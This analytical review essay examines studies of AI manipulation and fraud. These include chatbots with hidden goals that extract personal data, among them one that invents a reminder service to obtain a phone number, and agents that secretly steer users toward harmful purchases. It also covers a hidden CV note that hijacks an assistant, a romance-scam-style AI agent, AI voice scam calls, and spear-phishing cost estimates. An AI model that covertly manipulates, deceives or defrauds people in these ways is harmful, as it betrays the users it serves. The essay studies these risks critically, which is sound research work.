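ViKing posed as a human caller, whereas people who open a chatbot know that a machine is answering. They may not know, however, what its operator has instructed it to find out or recommend. They also start the conversation themselves, usually because they want help, so a question about their age or job can look like part of the service.

### What the chatbots collected

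A trial at King's College London provides the most detailed evidence on what people disclose to chatbots with a hidden goal. Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to twelve chatbots, which combined three language models (a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from Mistral) with four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbots had no hidden goal. The blunt ones asked for personal information at every turn. The benefit-first ones dealt with the user's request before asking. The sympathetic ones did the same, but also responded with empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

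The sympathetic chatbot relied on reciprocity, people's tendency to return what they are given. In conversation, people often share something personal after someone else does. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. All had used chatbots before, and nearly all had used ChatGPT.

The ordinary chatbot collected almost no personal information. The sympathetic chatbot collected more, and the blunt and benefit-first chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between those two. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country. They gave health conditions and income less often, either because they held back or because the chatbots seldom asked.

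Zhan and colleagues had expected the benefit-first chatbot to collect the most. It did no better than the blunt one, possibly because the two behaved similarly. In 54 per cent of its conversations, the blunt chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking for anything, without being instructed to.

The amount of personal information collected also depended on the model, partly because some models asked more persistently. The large Llama model collected the most and often asked several personal questions at once. People felt it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as a greater risk to their privacy. The Mistral model collected the least. It usually asked for personal information in the first two or three exchanges, then drifted into just answering questions.

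To find out what people would disclose without a conversation, the researchers showed 50 new participants an ordinary web form. It offered a more personal chat in return for details such as age, income and religion, with one button for providing data and another for continuing without. Twelve people (24 per cent) disclosed something, compared with 39 of 40 who used the benefit-first chatbot on the large model and 40 of 43 who used the sympathetic one. The often-quoted figure of "over 90 per cent" comes from these two chatbot groups, which the researchers chose because their chatbots had been the most successful.

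The gap is far too large to be chance, but conversation may not explain all of it, because the form and the chatbots differed in other ways. The form let people skip every question with one click, before they had received any help. The chatbots had no skip button, and a person who mentioned a hobby in passing counted as having disclosed something. The researchers also removed 30 people from the main trial who had barely used their chatbot, but they kept people who skipped the form.

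Zhan and colleagues also report that people answered 84 to 88 per cent of these two chatbots' personal questions, while only 6 per cent of people completed the whole form. Those figures aren't comparable, because someone who left just one field blank would not count as having completed the form.

### Fewer answers, but more honest ones

The sympathetic approach obtained less information than the blunt and benefit-first approaches, although the paper's abstract calls it the most effective. Its advantage was that people saw less risk in it and were less likely to say they had given false answers. It did not differ significantly in trust or reported false answers from the ordinary chatbot, which hardly asked for anything.

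The researchers tested these reports by comparing what people had told the chatbot with Prolific's records of details such as age, gender and country. They randomly sampled 70 participants who said they had given false details and 70 who said they had not. They could check 41 of those who said they had given false details, and 40 of them had given details that didn't match. They could check 20 of the others, and 17 of them had given matching details. In all, 57 of the 61 people checked (93 per cent) had described their own behaviour correctly.

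Of the 40 confirmed cases of false information, 16 involved the blunt chatbot, 17 the benefit-first one, four the sympathetic one and three the ordinary one, although similar numbers of people had used each. Part of this difference could arise because a chatbot that obtains more ages and countries gives people more chances to lie about them. The check also can't detect lies about health or income, since Prolific's records don't cover those.

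The trial also doesn't show which chatbot obtained the most true information. Suppose a blunt chatbot collects ten details, three of them false, and a sympathetic one collects six, all true. The blunt one has collected more true details (seven), but its operator doesn't know which seven are true. That is a serious problem if the operator wants to impersonate the user, but a minor one if they want a rough advertising profile.

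The conversations help to explain the difference. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the blunt chatbot and a fifth of those with the benefit-first one. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. Another, who wanted advice on changing jobs, was annoyed to be asked their name and age and had to repeat the request. Some gave a nickname or a vague answer, such as an age range.

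The sympathetic chatbot's questions followed more closely from what people had just said. One person who wanted honeymoon ideas ended up explaining how the couple had met and that their mother opposed the marriage. Nobody reported discomfort with this chatbot, though a few people found its stories about others artificial. The trial can't show how much reciprocity itself contributed, because the chatbot used empathy, stories and a promise of confidentiality together.

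These results partly support two predictions that seemed to conflict. A persistent agent made people suspicious, as the sceptics would expect, and people mostly did not suspect a warm one, as the research on romance scams suggests. But suspicion often led people to give a false answer instead of ending the conversation.

### When answering a question is being manipulated

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes manipulation as covert influence that serves a hidden objective, often by exploiting people's biases or emotions. By that definition, a chatbot with a hidden goal has manipulated someone only if it also influenced what they did. A person who tells a chatbot their age while asking about exercise has a sensible reason to do so, so the disclosure does not by itself show manipulation.

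The King's College trial gives only limited evidence of such influence. Its ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal information, so the comparison mainly shows that people answer questions when a chatbot asks them. A better comparison would use an honest chatbot that asked the same questions in the same tone because its task required the answers. If people told both chatbots the same things, the hidden goal would not have changed their behaviour, though the operator would still have deceived them about the purpose. Researchers could also tell another group the real purpose beforehand, and any drop in disclosure would show how much depended on concealing it.

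*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recruited 84 people, mostly Chinese university students. Each held nine conversations with chatbots about study, work and daily life. Some chatbots secretly tried to get a particular kind of information, such as financial or medical details, using tactics that included steering the conversation gradually, making a wrong guess for the user to correct, and inventing a reason for needing the information. The comparison chatbot had the same hidden goal and the same instructions to conceal it, but used none of these tactics.

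People disclosed some personal information in 97.3 per cent of conversations with the tactics and 54.8 per cent without them. They disclosed the kind of information the chatbot was meant to obtain in 61.7 per cent of conversations with the tactics and 20.2 per cent without them, and the paper's headline increase of 205 per cent comes from these two rates. But the same passage gives a rate of 32.7 per cent for the comparison chatbot, and separate rates for the six versions with tactics that average about 57 per cent. On those figures, the increase is only about 75 per cent. The study's rates are also imprecise, because it had only about six people for each of its fourteen combinations of tactic and goal.

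This comparison can show that the tactics made a difference, but not that people told these chatbots more than they would have told an honest one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation, based partly on the finding that users trusted the most successful version about as much as the comparison chatbot. But both chatbots were concealing something, so equal trust doesn't show that users found either one as trustworthy as an honest assistant. To protect participants' anonymity, the researchers did not check whether the information was true, though participants said afterwards that they had used real details.

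The participants' comments show why it is hard to distinguish pressure from an honest request for information. Many thought the chatbot asked its questions to help it do its job, and people would think the same of an honest assistant that needed the details. One found it "hard to refuse the chatbot due to its enthusiastic appearance," which sounds more like pressure.

In a much clearer example from the published conversations, a student who was struggling to revise for exams gave a phone number after the chatbot offered to send personalised reminders. No reminder service existed, so the chatbot obtained the number by deception, even if an honest chatbot might have obtained it too. In another conversation, a participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it. Explicit warnings similarly helped people to refuse ViKing.

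### Advice that serves somebody else

Manipulation is easier to recognise when researchers decide in advance which choice is best for the person. Sabour and colleagues did this with 233 people, who considered either purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop) or emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work). Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and a cheap one with a costly subscription. People rated all four options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

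A neutral agent tried to serve the user's interests. A manipulative agent secretly promoted one of the harmful options. A third agent had the same secret aim and a list of established tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. The table gives the share of decisions in which people's top choice changed for the worse or for the better. A switch from one harmful option to another counts as a change for the worse.

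| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: changed for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: changed for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: changed for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: changed for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The manipulative agent therefore increased changes for the worse by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues also report the gaps as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

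*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

Both gaps have an *h* of 0.68. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The figures in the table match the reported effect, but the abstract gives different purchase rates (62.3 and 35.8 per cent), which would produce an *h* of about 0.54.

After the conversation about purchases, people who had talked to the manipulative agent also rated the secretly promoted option higher, at an average of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 5.7 among those who had talked to the neutral agent. The difference is about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.48). The two groups' ratings had been almost identical before the conversation.

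This is the strongest control group among the studies here, because both groups discussed the same options at similar length and only the agent's aim and instructions differed. But the neutral agent gave good advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm done by a bad adviser with the benefit of a good one. A third group that rated the options twice without advice would have separated the two. Some people in that group would probably have changed their minds too, since more than a quarter of purchase decisions changed for the worse even with the neutral agent.

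Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence them. That goes too far, because the plain manipulative agent was also told to consider each user's beliefs, emotions and personality before replying, and was given the results of a personality test. It may have arrived at similar tactics without the list. This could also explain why tactics mattered more in the Beijing study, where the comparison chatbot had no such way to study the user.

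Few people mentioned that the agent might have a motive of its own. In the groups that discussed purchases, 5 of 38 people mentioned this after talking to the plain manipulative agent and 11 of 38 after talking to the manipulative agent with tactics, compared with none of 40 in the neutral group. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have suspected one. Most people still called the manipulative agents helpful.

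Participants spent no money, and the problems belonged to fictional users, so these results measure stated preferences rather than compliance. The researchers also excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, a sensible precaution that leaves out some of the people bad emotional advice could harm most.

### Assistants that an outsider has corrupted

An assistant can also come to serve someone else without its operator intending it. *Are You Sure?* tested whether people notice that something is wrong with work they have delegated to such an assistant. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine realistic tasks with an AI assistant. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV made the assistant rank that applicant too highly. In others, the assistant overstated a patient's depression score, recommended a malicious software package, or added ten dollars to the price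 of a rival taxi service.

Among participants who had seen only a general warning at the start, the headline detection rate was just 8.6 per cent, even counting those who answered "unsure" when the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. This is probably a share of tasks rather than people, because the paper elsewhere counts 85 of the 303 participants (28 per cent) as having perceived an attack. Only 2.7 per cent correctly described what had happened.

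People who missed an attack weren't necessarily gullible. Users could discover the inflated taxi fare only by checking the price elsewhere, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an assistant. The study also had no comparison group whose assistants worked properly, so it's unclear how many of the people who reported something unusual had detected the attack and how many would have reported something anyway.

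From participants' comments and answers, the researchers identified six ways in which people's attention or judgement failed:

- They concentrated on finishing the task and had no attention left for security.
- They checked the first few results and trusted the rest.
- They accepted the risk because the assistant was so useful.
- They took a security warning as a sign that the system was well made, and trusted it more.
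- They assumed that an assistant that performed well must also be safe.
- They became less careful as good experiences accumulated.

The researchers think these failures reinforce one another because people check a useful assistant less and, having checked it less, trust it more. This is plausible, but a single session of about 40 minutes can't show whether the effect builds over time.

Expertise offered no clear protection. Under the general warning, people with advanced technical skills noticed problems 6.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.6 per cent for other users. On the task with the malicious software package, the figures were 0 and 8.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that experts judge the quality of the assistant's work and take for granted how it was produced. They report no significance test for these gaps. Even if every task counts as a separate observation, the interval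 for the overall gap runs from about 2 points in the experts' favour to 7 points in the other users' favour. The data are therefore only weak evidence that experts are worse at catching these attacks, though they are a good reason not to rely on experts to do so.

Of the people who trusted the assistant less during a task, 23 per cent noticed a problem, compared with 7 per cent of those who trusted it more. This may not mean that scepticism helps people notice problems, because noticing a problem would itself reduce trust. The trust people reported before the experiment did not predict how often they noticed problems, although those who noticed at least one had started with slightly lower trust on average.

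Each participant received one of three warnings: the general notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the assistant's output looked suspicious. The reminder raised the share of cases in which people reported something unusual to 20 per cent, and the alert raised it to 25 per cent.

The alert worked best where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6 to 40 per cent for a cover letter and from 10 to 50 per cent for a web search, but only from 8 to 15 per cent for the taxi fares. These rates are rough, because the alert group had 60 people according to the paper's tables, or about 20 per task, but 99 according to its text. The warnings could also backfire. People who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often said they trusted AI systems more afterwards, and some explained that the warnings had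 made them feel safe.

The researchers also propose using their platform as a "security flight simulator" in which people learn by experiencing a harmless attack. Among participants who had received a reminder or an alert and noticed an attack, more than 90 per cent said they would be more cautious in future. That figure excludes people who noticed nothing, and the researchers did not test whether participants were more careful when given another corrupted assistant later.

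## Whether AI agents obtain more than human callers and texters

The chatbot studies had no human in the operator's role, so they can't show whether a person with the same goal would have obtained less. ViKing was compared with a human hacker, but the hacker made only 20 calls, too few to show whether either did better. In charity appeals, an AI has raised more than professional canvassers. Outside such appeals, the evidence comes mainly from a text-message experiment, in which the AI did better than people, and a survey about phone calls, in which the best AI voices did about as well as human ones.

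### A week of text messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes an experiment in which 22 people each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers for seven days. One stranger was a person and the other an AI agent, but the researchers presented both as people. Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner and could send only text.

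Gressel and colleagues gave the human and AI partners similar personas and a seven-day agenda based on the playbooks of romance scam gangs, though the chats stayed platonic. The AI began with small talk about food, hobbies and childhood. On the fourth day it claimed to be ill, which invited sympathy. On the fifth it said it had recovered and was helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the seventh it asked the participant to install the app and review it. The app, a harmless one from an official store, stood in for the fake investment platform that a real gang would want a victim to install.

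Participants then rated both partners from one to five on questions such as whether they could talk freely to them or count on them to keep a promise. The AI scored higher on the combined measure of trust. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007). The evidence for a gap was strongest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). It was weaker for reliability (p = 0.076), which may matter more when a partner asks for money.

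Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI partner, and one called its company "almost addictive". The effect of its skill as a listener is hard to separate from the effect of its availability. The agent could restart a conversation after a long silence, while the human partners took part as one of their duties as university employees. Participants may have come to trust the AI because it was available more often, even if its individual messages were no better than a person's. The comparison is still fair, because an operator would benefit from that availability too.

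### Ten installations against four

On the last day, 46 per cent of participants installed the AI partner's app and 18 per cent installed the human partner's, which means 10 and 4 of the 22. For samples this small, the Wilson interval is more accurate than the approximation used for larger ones:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The range is about 27 to 65 per cent for the AI and 7 to 39 per cent for the human partners. The overlap doesn't settle whether the partners differed, because the same 22 people received both requests. People who agreed to install what both partners recommended, or refused both, affect the two totals equally, so only those who agreed to one and refused the other help to show which partner was more successful.

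A paired test, such as McNemar's, therefore looks only at those people. If the two partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have favoured the human as the AI, like a coin toss. The result depends on how many people installed both apps:

| Installed both | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
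| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the top row, for instance, all six people who treated the partners differently favoured the AI, and the chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. Gressel and colleagues call the gap in installations significant, but they report no test for it and don't say how many people installed both apps. The gap is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. That could well have happened, since someone willing to install one app may be willing to install another.

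Even a significant gap might not be due to whether the partner was an AI or a human. The AI recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app and gave a different reason for the request. Some participants may have had more use for a productivity app. The AI had also told the story about helping a friend two days before its request, which made installing the app look like a favour. Randomly assigning the apps and stories to the partners would have removed this problem.

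The human partners had only six hours of training over two days, whereas a worker in a scam compound has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. But a scam worker with dozens of chats open may give each victim less attention than the human partners gave each participant.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew early, citing lack of time or interest. Counting them all as not complying lowers the compliance rates to 31 per cent for the AI and 13 per cent for the human partners. The withdrawals don't obviously favour either side, because every participant had one partner of each kind, but the people who stayed probably enjoyed chatting with strangers more than most. The partners also mentioned on the seventh day that the study was ending, and a request to install an app seems safer inside a university study than outside one.

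The trust scores are fairly good evidence that an AI agent can win more trust than people with brief training, as the good-listener argument predicts. The installations support the same conclusion but would be weak evidence on their own. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and a current model might widen the gap.

### Scam workers who already write with AI

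Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in the scam industry and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Most of the workers had held junior posts, and most of those were survivors of trafficking. Another 30 had held roles such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer and AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how the work is done than of how common each practice is.

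In one division in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the roughly 300 staff looked for targets and built trust by text, the kind of work that the agent did in the experiment. The other 13 per cent handled management, money laundering, technology and the final push for payment. From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 interviewees about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish the tone of messages, translate them and draft replies based on the chat so far. One worker said, "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English."

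Some gangs were also testing whether one worker could use AI to answer several victims at once. But nobody described an agent that ran the whole trust-building stage alone, as the one in the experiment did.

The comparison that matters for victims may therefore be between an AI agent and a person with AI help, but the experiment didn't include anyone with AI help. Such a person can write fluently in a language they don't know and still improvise when a victim objects. AI help could also delay full automation by making cheap human labour more productive. Gressel and colleagues expect automation anyway, partly because police raids threaten compounds full of workers, and an operation that runs on AI agents needs no compound.

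### AI and human voices in the same scam

The survey by Heiding and colleagues had far more participants than the texting experiment but measured only stated willingness. The researchers randomly assigned 4,100 adults, representative of American internet users, to 37 conditions of about 110 people each. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript. Some of the material was innocent, and the rest came from five scams: a call from MasterCard, a call from Gmail support, a request for a donation, a police call about a grandmother and a call from a sister in distress.

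The AI versions came from six voice systems, made by Meta, Google, OpenAI, Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Four of the eight authors worked at Meta, which is a reason to be careful when ranking the systems. However, listeners to the innocent recordings rated Sesame's voice as significantly more human than Meta's.

Across the five scams, 16.5 per cent of people answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would comply. The highest rate was 36.1 per cent, for the sister in distress, whose voice ElevenLabs had cloned. A survey of this size presumably used the same voice for everyone, so participants probably had to imagine it was their own sister's. A clone of a real relative's voice could be more convincing because they would recognise it, but they could also ring the relative back.

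Compliance varied widely with the story. Heiding and colleagues report that the odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for the sister as for MasterCard. Since the sister's rate was 36.1 per cent, this implies a rate of just under 10 per cent for MasterCard. The donation request had about three times the MasterCard odds, which implies a rate of roughly 24 per cent. The same five AI systems voiced both of these scams, so the voices can't explain the difference.

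The donation scam also allows a rough comparison between AI and human callers. When a human voice made the request, 32.6 per cent of people said they would or might give, compared with an estimated 24 per cent for AI. The AI estimate may include some people who heard the human version, in which case the true AI rate was lower. Only about 110 people heard the human voice, so the interval for the human rate runs from roughly 24 to 41 per cent. The human caller may have been more successful, but the sample is too small to be sure.

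The claim that AI voices match human ones therefore relies more on how listeners rated the callers. In the innocent recordings, Sesame's was the only standard AI voice that listeners rated as human as a real person's, though ElevenLabs' cloned voice also reached that level. In the scams, the best AI voices were rated about as highly as the human ones, and occasionally slightly higher. Similar ratings don't prove equal success, though. With 110 people in each group and compliance near 25 per cent, the margin of error for the difference between one AI voice and one human voice is about 11 percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a modest advantage for either.

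Heiding and colleagues found that a caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else they measured, whether or not listeners thought the caller was human. This evidence is limited because the same people rated the persuasiveness and said whether they would comply, and someone inclined to comply would naturally rate the caller as persuasive. There is firmer evidence that scam content lowered people's ratings of the caller in both recordings and transcripts, which suggests that they were reacting more to the request than to flaws in the voice.

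These results could occur even if AI is no better than people at persuasion. They fit the view that AI callers are dangerous because they are cheap to run, provided that people's answers are at least somewhat related to what they would actually do.

### Telling the voices apart

Listeners correctly identified AI voices 70.3 per cent of the time, but human voices only 24.3 to 45.8 per cent of the time, depending on the recording. They mostly suspected that a voice was AI, even when it was human. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of voice was between 47 and 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a listener who called every voice AI.

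Sesame's voice was the hardest to detect, and listeners identified it as AI 66.3 per cent of the time. People who read transcripts identified the AI 53 per cent of the time. In 12 longer interviews, several participants told Heiding and colleagues that an AI's voice had made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing. An AI may therefore be easier to detect in a phone call than in a text message.

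Experience with AI didn't help people identify AI callers. People who never used AI identified them 54.4 per cent of the time, and people who used it often did so 51.2 per cent of the time. Frequent users of voice assistants also did no better than people who never used them. These figures are well below 70.3 per cent, probably because they include people who read transcripts.

The texting experiment seems to contradict this, because 20 of its 22 participants identified the AI partner once Gressel and colleagues revealed that there was one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, which made odd moments look like obvious clues. During the week, some participants had briefly wondered about the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all had decided it was human. Hindsight can't fully explain the result, though, because people who had noticed no difference between their partners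 would have been right only about half the time. Choosing between two partners after a week of messages is also much easier than judging one voice on its own.

### What an hour of AI calls earns

Heiding and colleagues estimate that an operator loses $27 an hour on a human caller paid American wages. AI calls using voices from Meta, OpenAI and Play.AI also lose money, but those using Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system first takes an estimated 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, or $16,120, and the researchers calculate how many days of continuous calling would recover that sum.

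Each system's hourly profit is $16,120 divided by the hours in those days. The last column of the table adds an invented running cost of $5 an hour to show how much of the assumed compliance an operator would need to break even.

| System | Days to recover $16,120 | Profit per hour | Share of assumed compliance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 226 | $2.97 | 63% |
| Gemini | 282 | $2.38 | 68% |
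| Sesame | 655 | $1.03 | 83% |

The development cost matters less than those waits suggest, because an operator can run many calls at once. With ElevenLabs, ten lines would recover it in about 23 days. The estimate of 260 hours is uncertain, because Heiding and colleagues gave the same figure in their spear-phishing study for their work on an email tool.

The compliance rate matters much more. Suppose calls earn a profit of *π* dollars an hour at the assumed rate and cost *c* dollars an hour to run. If people comply only a fraction *f* as often, the profit becomes

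*f*(*π* + *c*) − *c*

With the invented cost of $5, halving compliance turns ElevenLabs' profit of $2.97 into a loss of about $1. The exact cost hardly affects this conclusion, because halving compliance produces a loss whenever an hour of calls costs more than its expected profit. If people complied a tenth as often, ElevenLabs would be profitable only if calls cost less than about 33 cents an hour. A single malicious call by ViKing cost 39 cents, though ViKing is an older system.

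A fall of that size is quite possible when people receive a real call instead of answering a survey, so the sceptics' doubts apply to the economic argument too. The argument is stronger where a success is worth far more, as with a password that opens a company's network, because that could cover the cost of thousands of failed calls, while modest sums taken from individuals couldn't.

The result also depends on where the human caller lives. In an online comment, Heiding wrote that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models, but he expected this to change in the coming years. The survey's figures are consistent with that. The spear-phishing study used an average American wage of $34.55 an hour. If the voice study used a similar wage, a loss of $27 means a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour before wages. Paying that caller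 $2 leaves about $5.50, more than any AI voice earned. Trafficked labour gave the scam compounds the same cost advantage.

### Emails and single texts

The case for automation is stronger for written messages that need no conversation. In their spear-phishing study, Heiding and colleagues emailed 101 people, mostly from universities, who expected "targeted marketing emails". Twelve per cent of recipients clicked on an email adapted from ordinary spam. The rate was 54 per cent both for tailored emails by human experts and for those by an AI working alone, and 56 per cent for AI emails with human corrections.

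Those percentages correspond to 13 of 24 people for the experts and 14 of 26 for the AI alone. The interval for the difference is about 28 points in either direction, so the matching percentages don't establish that the AI and the experts were equally good. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Surprisingly, 8 of the 11 people who received those emails clicked (72 per cent), compared with 5 of the 13 who received emails without the error (38 per cent). The experts had also written one email to suit researchers in many fields, whereas the AI wrote a separate one for each person from what it found online.

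The difference in cost is much clearer. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research and write an email by hand, while the AI did both for about four cents. Assuming that each successful fraud brings in $136, they calculated that an AI campaign run by someone who could earn the average American wage breaks even if about 0.9 per cent of clicks lead to a payment, while the human experts would need about 23 per cent. The researchers had no data on how often a click leads to a payment, so they used a median of 2.35 per cent from ordinary online marketing. At that rate, the AI campaign earns about $66 an hour and the experts lose $31. At the lowest marketing rate they tried, 0.6 per cent, the AI campaign loses money too.

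AI emails, unlike AI voice calls, earn more than human labour even when that labour is cheap. At a wage of $2.25 an hour and the median rate, the AI earns $98 an hour and the experts earn $1.20. The email results therefore give much stronger support than the calls do to the view that AI's main advantage is its price.

AI-generated messages also fooled people slightly more often than human ones in a study at Brigham Young University in Utah, 28 per cent of the time compared with 21 per cent, according to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026). Recipients could tell which kind they had received only 52 per cent of the time. The study used GPT-4 because the work began about three years before the results came out, so a newer model might do better. But the human messages came from cybersecurity students, and as with the recruits in the texting experiment, beating them doesn't show that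 an AI would beat a professional fraudster.

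## Requests to change an opinion, give money or buy

People can use persuasive agents to commit fraud, but also to win votes, raise donations and sell products. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, which a survey can record in seconds. How well their results predict responses to requests for money or passwords depends on how closely people's actions follow their opinions.

### Experts against AI in typed arguments

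Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to change their mind on one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the partner was a human or an AI. The researchers measured opinions on a 100-point scale before and after, and compared the changes with those of people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

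The 295 human persuaders included ordinary recruits from Prolific and three kinds of expert:

- winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament
- debaters from world championships, who each held about five practice conversations beforehand
- canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers

The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance. Experts could also win cash bonuses of £1,000. After the debaters lost to the AI, the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments.

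The AI was more persuasive than every other group, including the coached debaters. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 7.5). The effects of both the humans and the AI shrank substantially within months.

The chat software put the humans at some disadvantage. To keep out AI-written text, it blocked pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could respond much faster. Canvassers also had to type, though they normally talk to people.

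### How much the facts explain

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and message length, that fell to about 12 and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. To see whether claims could account for the whole gap between AI and humans, they fitted a model that was roughly:

opinion afterwards = *a* + *b* × ln(number of claims) + *c* × (1 if the partner was an AI, 0 if human) + other terms

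Here *c* is the advantage that remains when an AI and a human make the same number of claims. The estimate was −0.9 points (−3.0 to 1.1) excluding the slowed-down AI and 1.4 points (−0.1 to 3.0) including it. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, so the number of claims could explain most of the gap.

But the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. Long, fast replies also contain more of other things, such as examples and answers to objections, and any of these could persuade people. The limit on speed and length, which the researchers did assign at random, lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7 points. That favours the factual explanation, though it also shows that the limit removed more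 than facts. A cleaner test would keep speed and length the same and vary only the number of claims.

### Eight weeks of covert arguing

In these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. Velez and colleagues tested an assistant that had to wait for the topic to come up. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

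One of three groups used a chatbot that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the user's view.

| | Covert arguing | One open conversation |
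|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the material on basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| When the researchers measured opinions | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The last row treats people's answers as votes in an imaginary referendum. Nobody voted, so even the 21 points measure opinion.

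The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguing. Part of the reason is that 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered a mention of basic income, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received an argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only the people who received one, the effect on them was about

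0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is twice the effect on the whole group but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains a small part of the gap.

The effect may also have faded before the final survey, which could explain more of the difference. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last day before that survey, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14, or two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

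The remaining difference probably comes from the arguments themselves. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in passing, at most once per session, while the user wanted help with something else. Extra mentions didn't seem to help. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, and those whose chats had offered the fewest received 0.78, but the first group changed their opinions no more than the second.

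In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can therefore have a larger effect when people are already discussing the subject it is slanted on, though opinions about social media may also be easier to change.

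People whose chatbot argued covertly were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the comparison group during the study, but the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

### Part of a £1 bonus

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations rather than opinions. People chatted by text for about ten minutes with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 study bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour plus prizes and came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Claude was instructed to rely on concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

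In the June version of the paper, people who talked to the AI gave 10.8 percentage points more of their bonus, or 10.8 pence more per person (95 per cent interval 6.4 to 15.1). The share who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher, and donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

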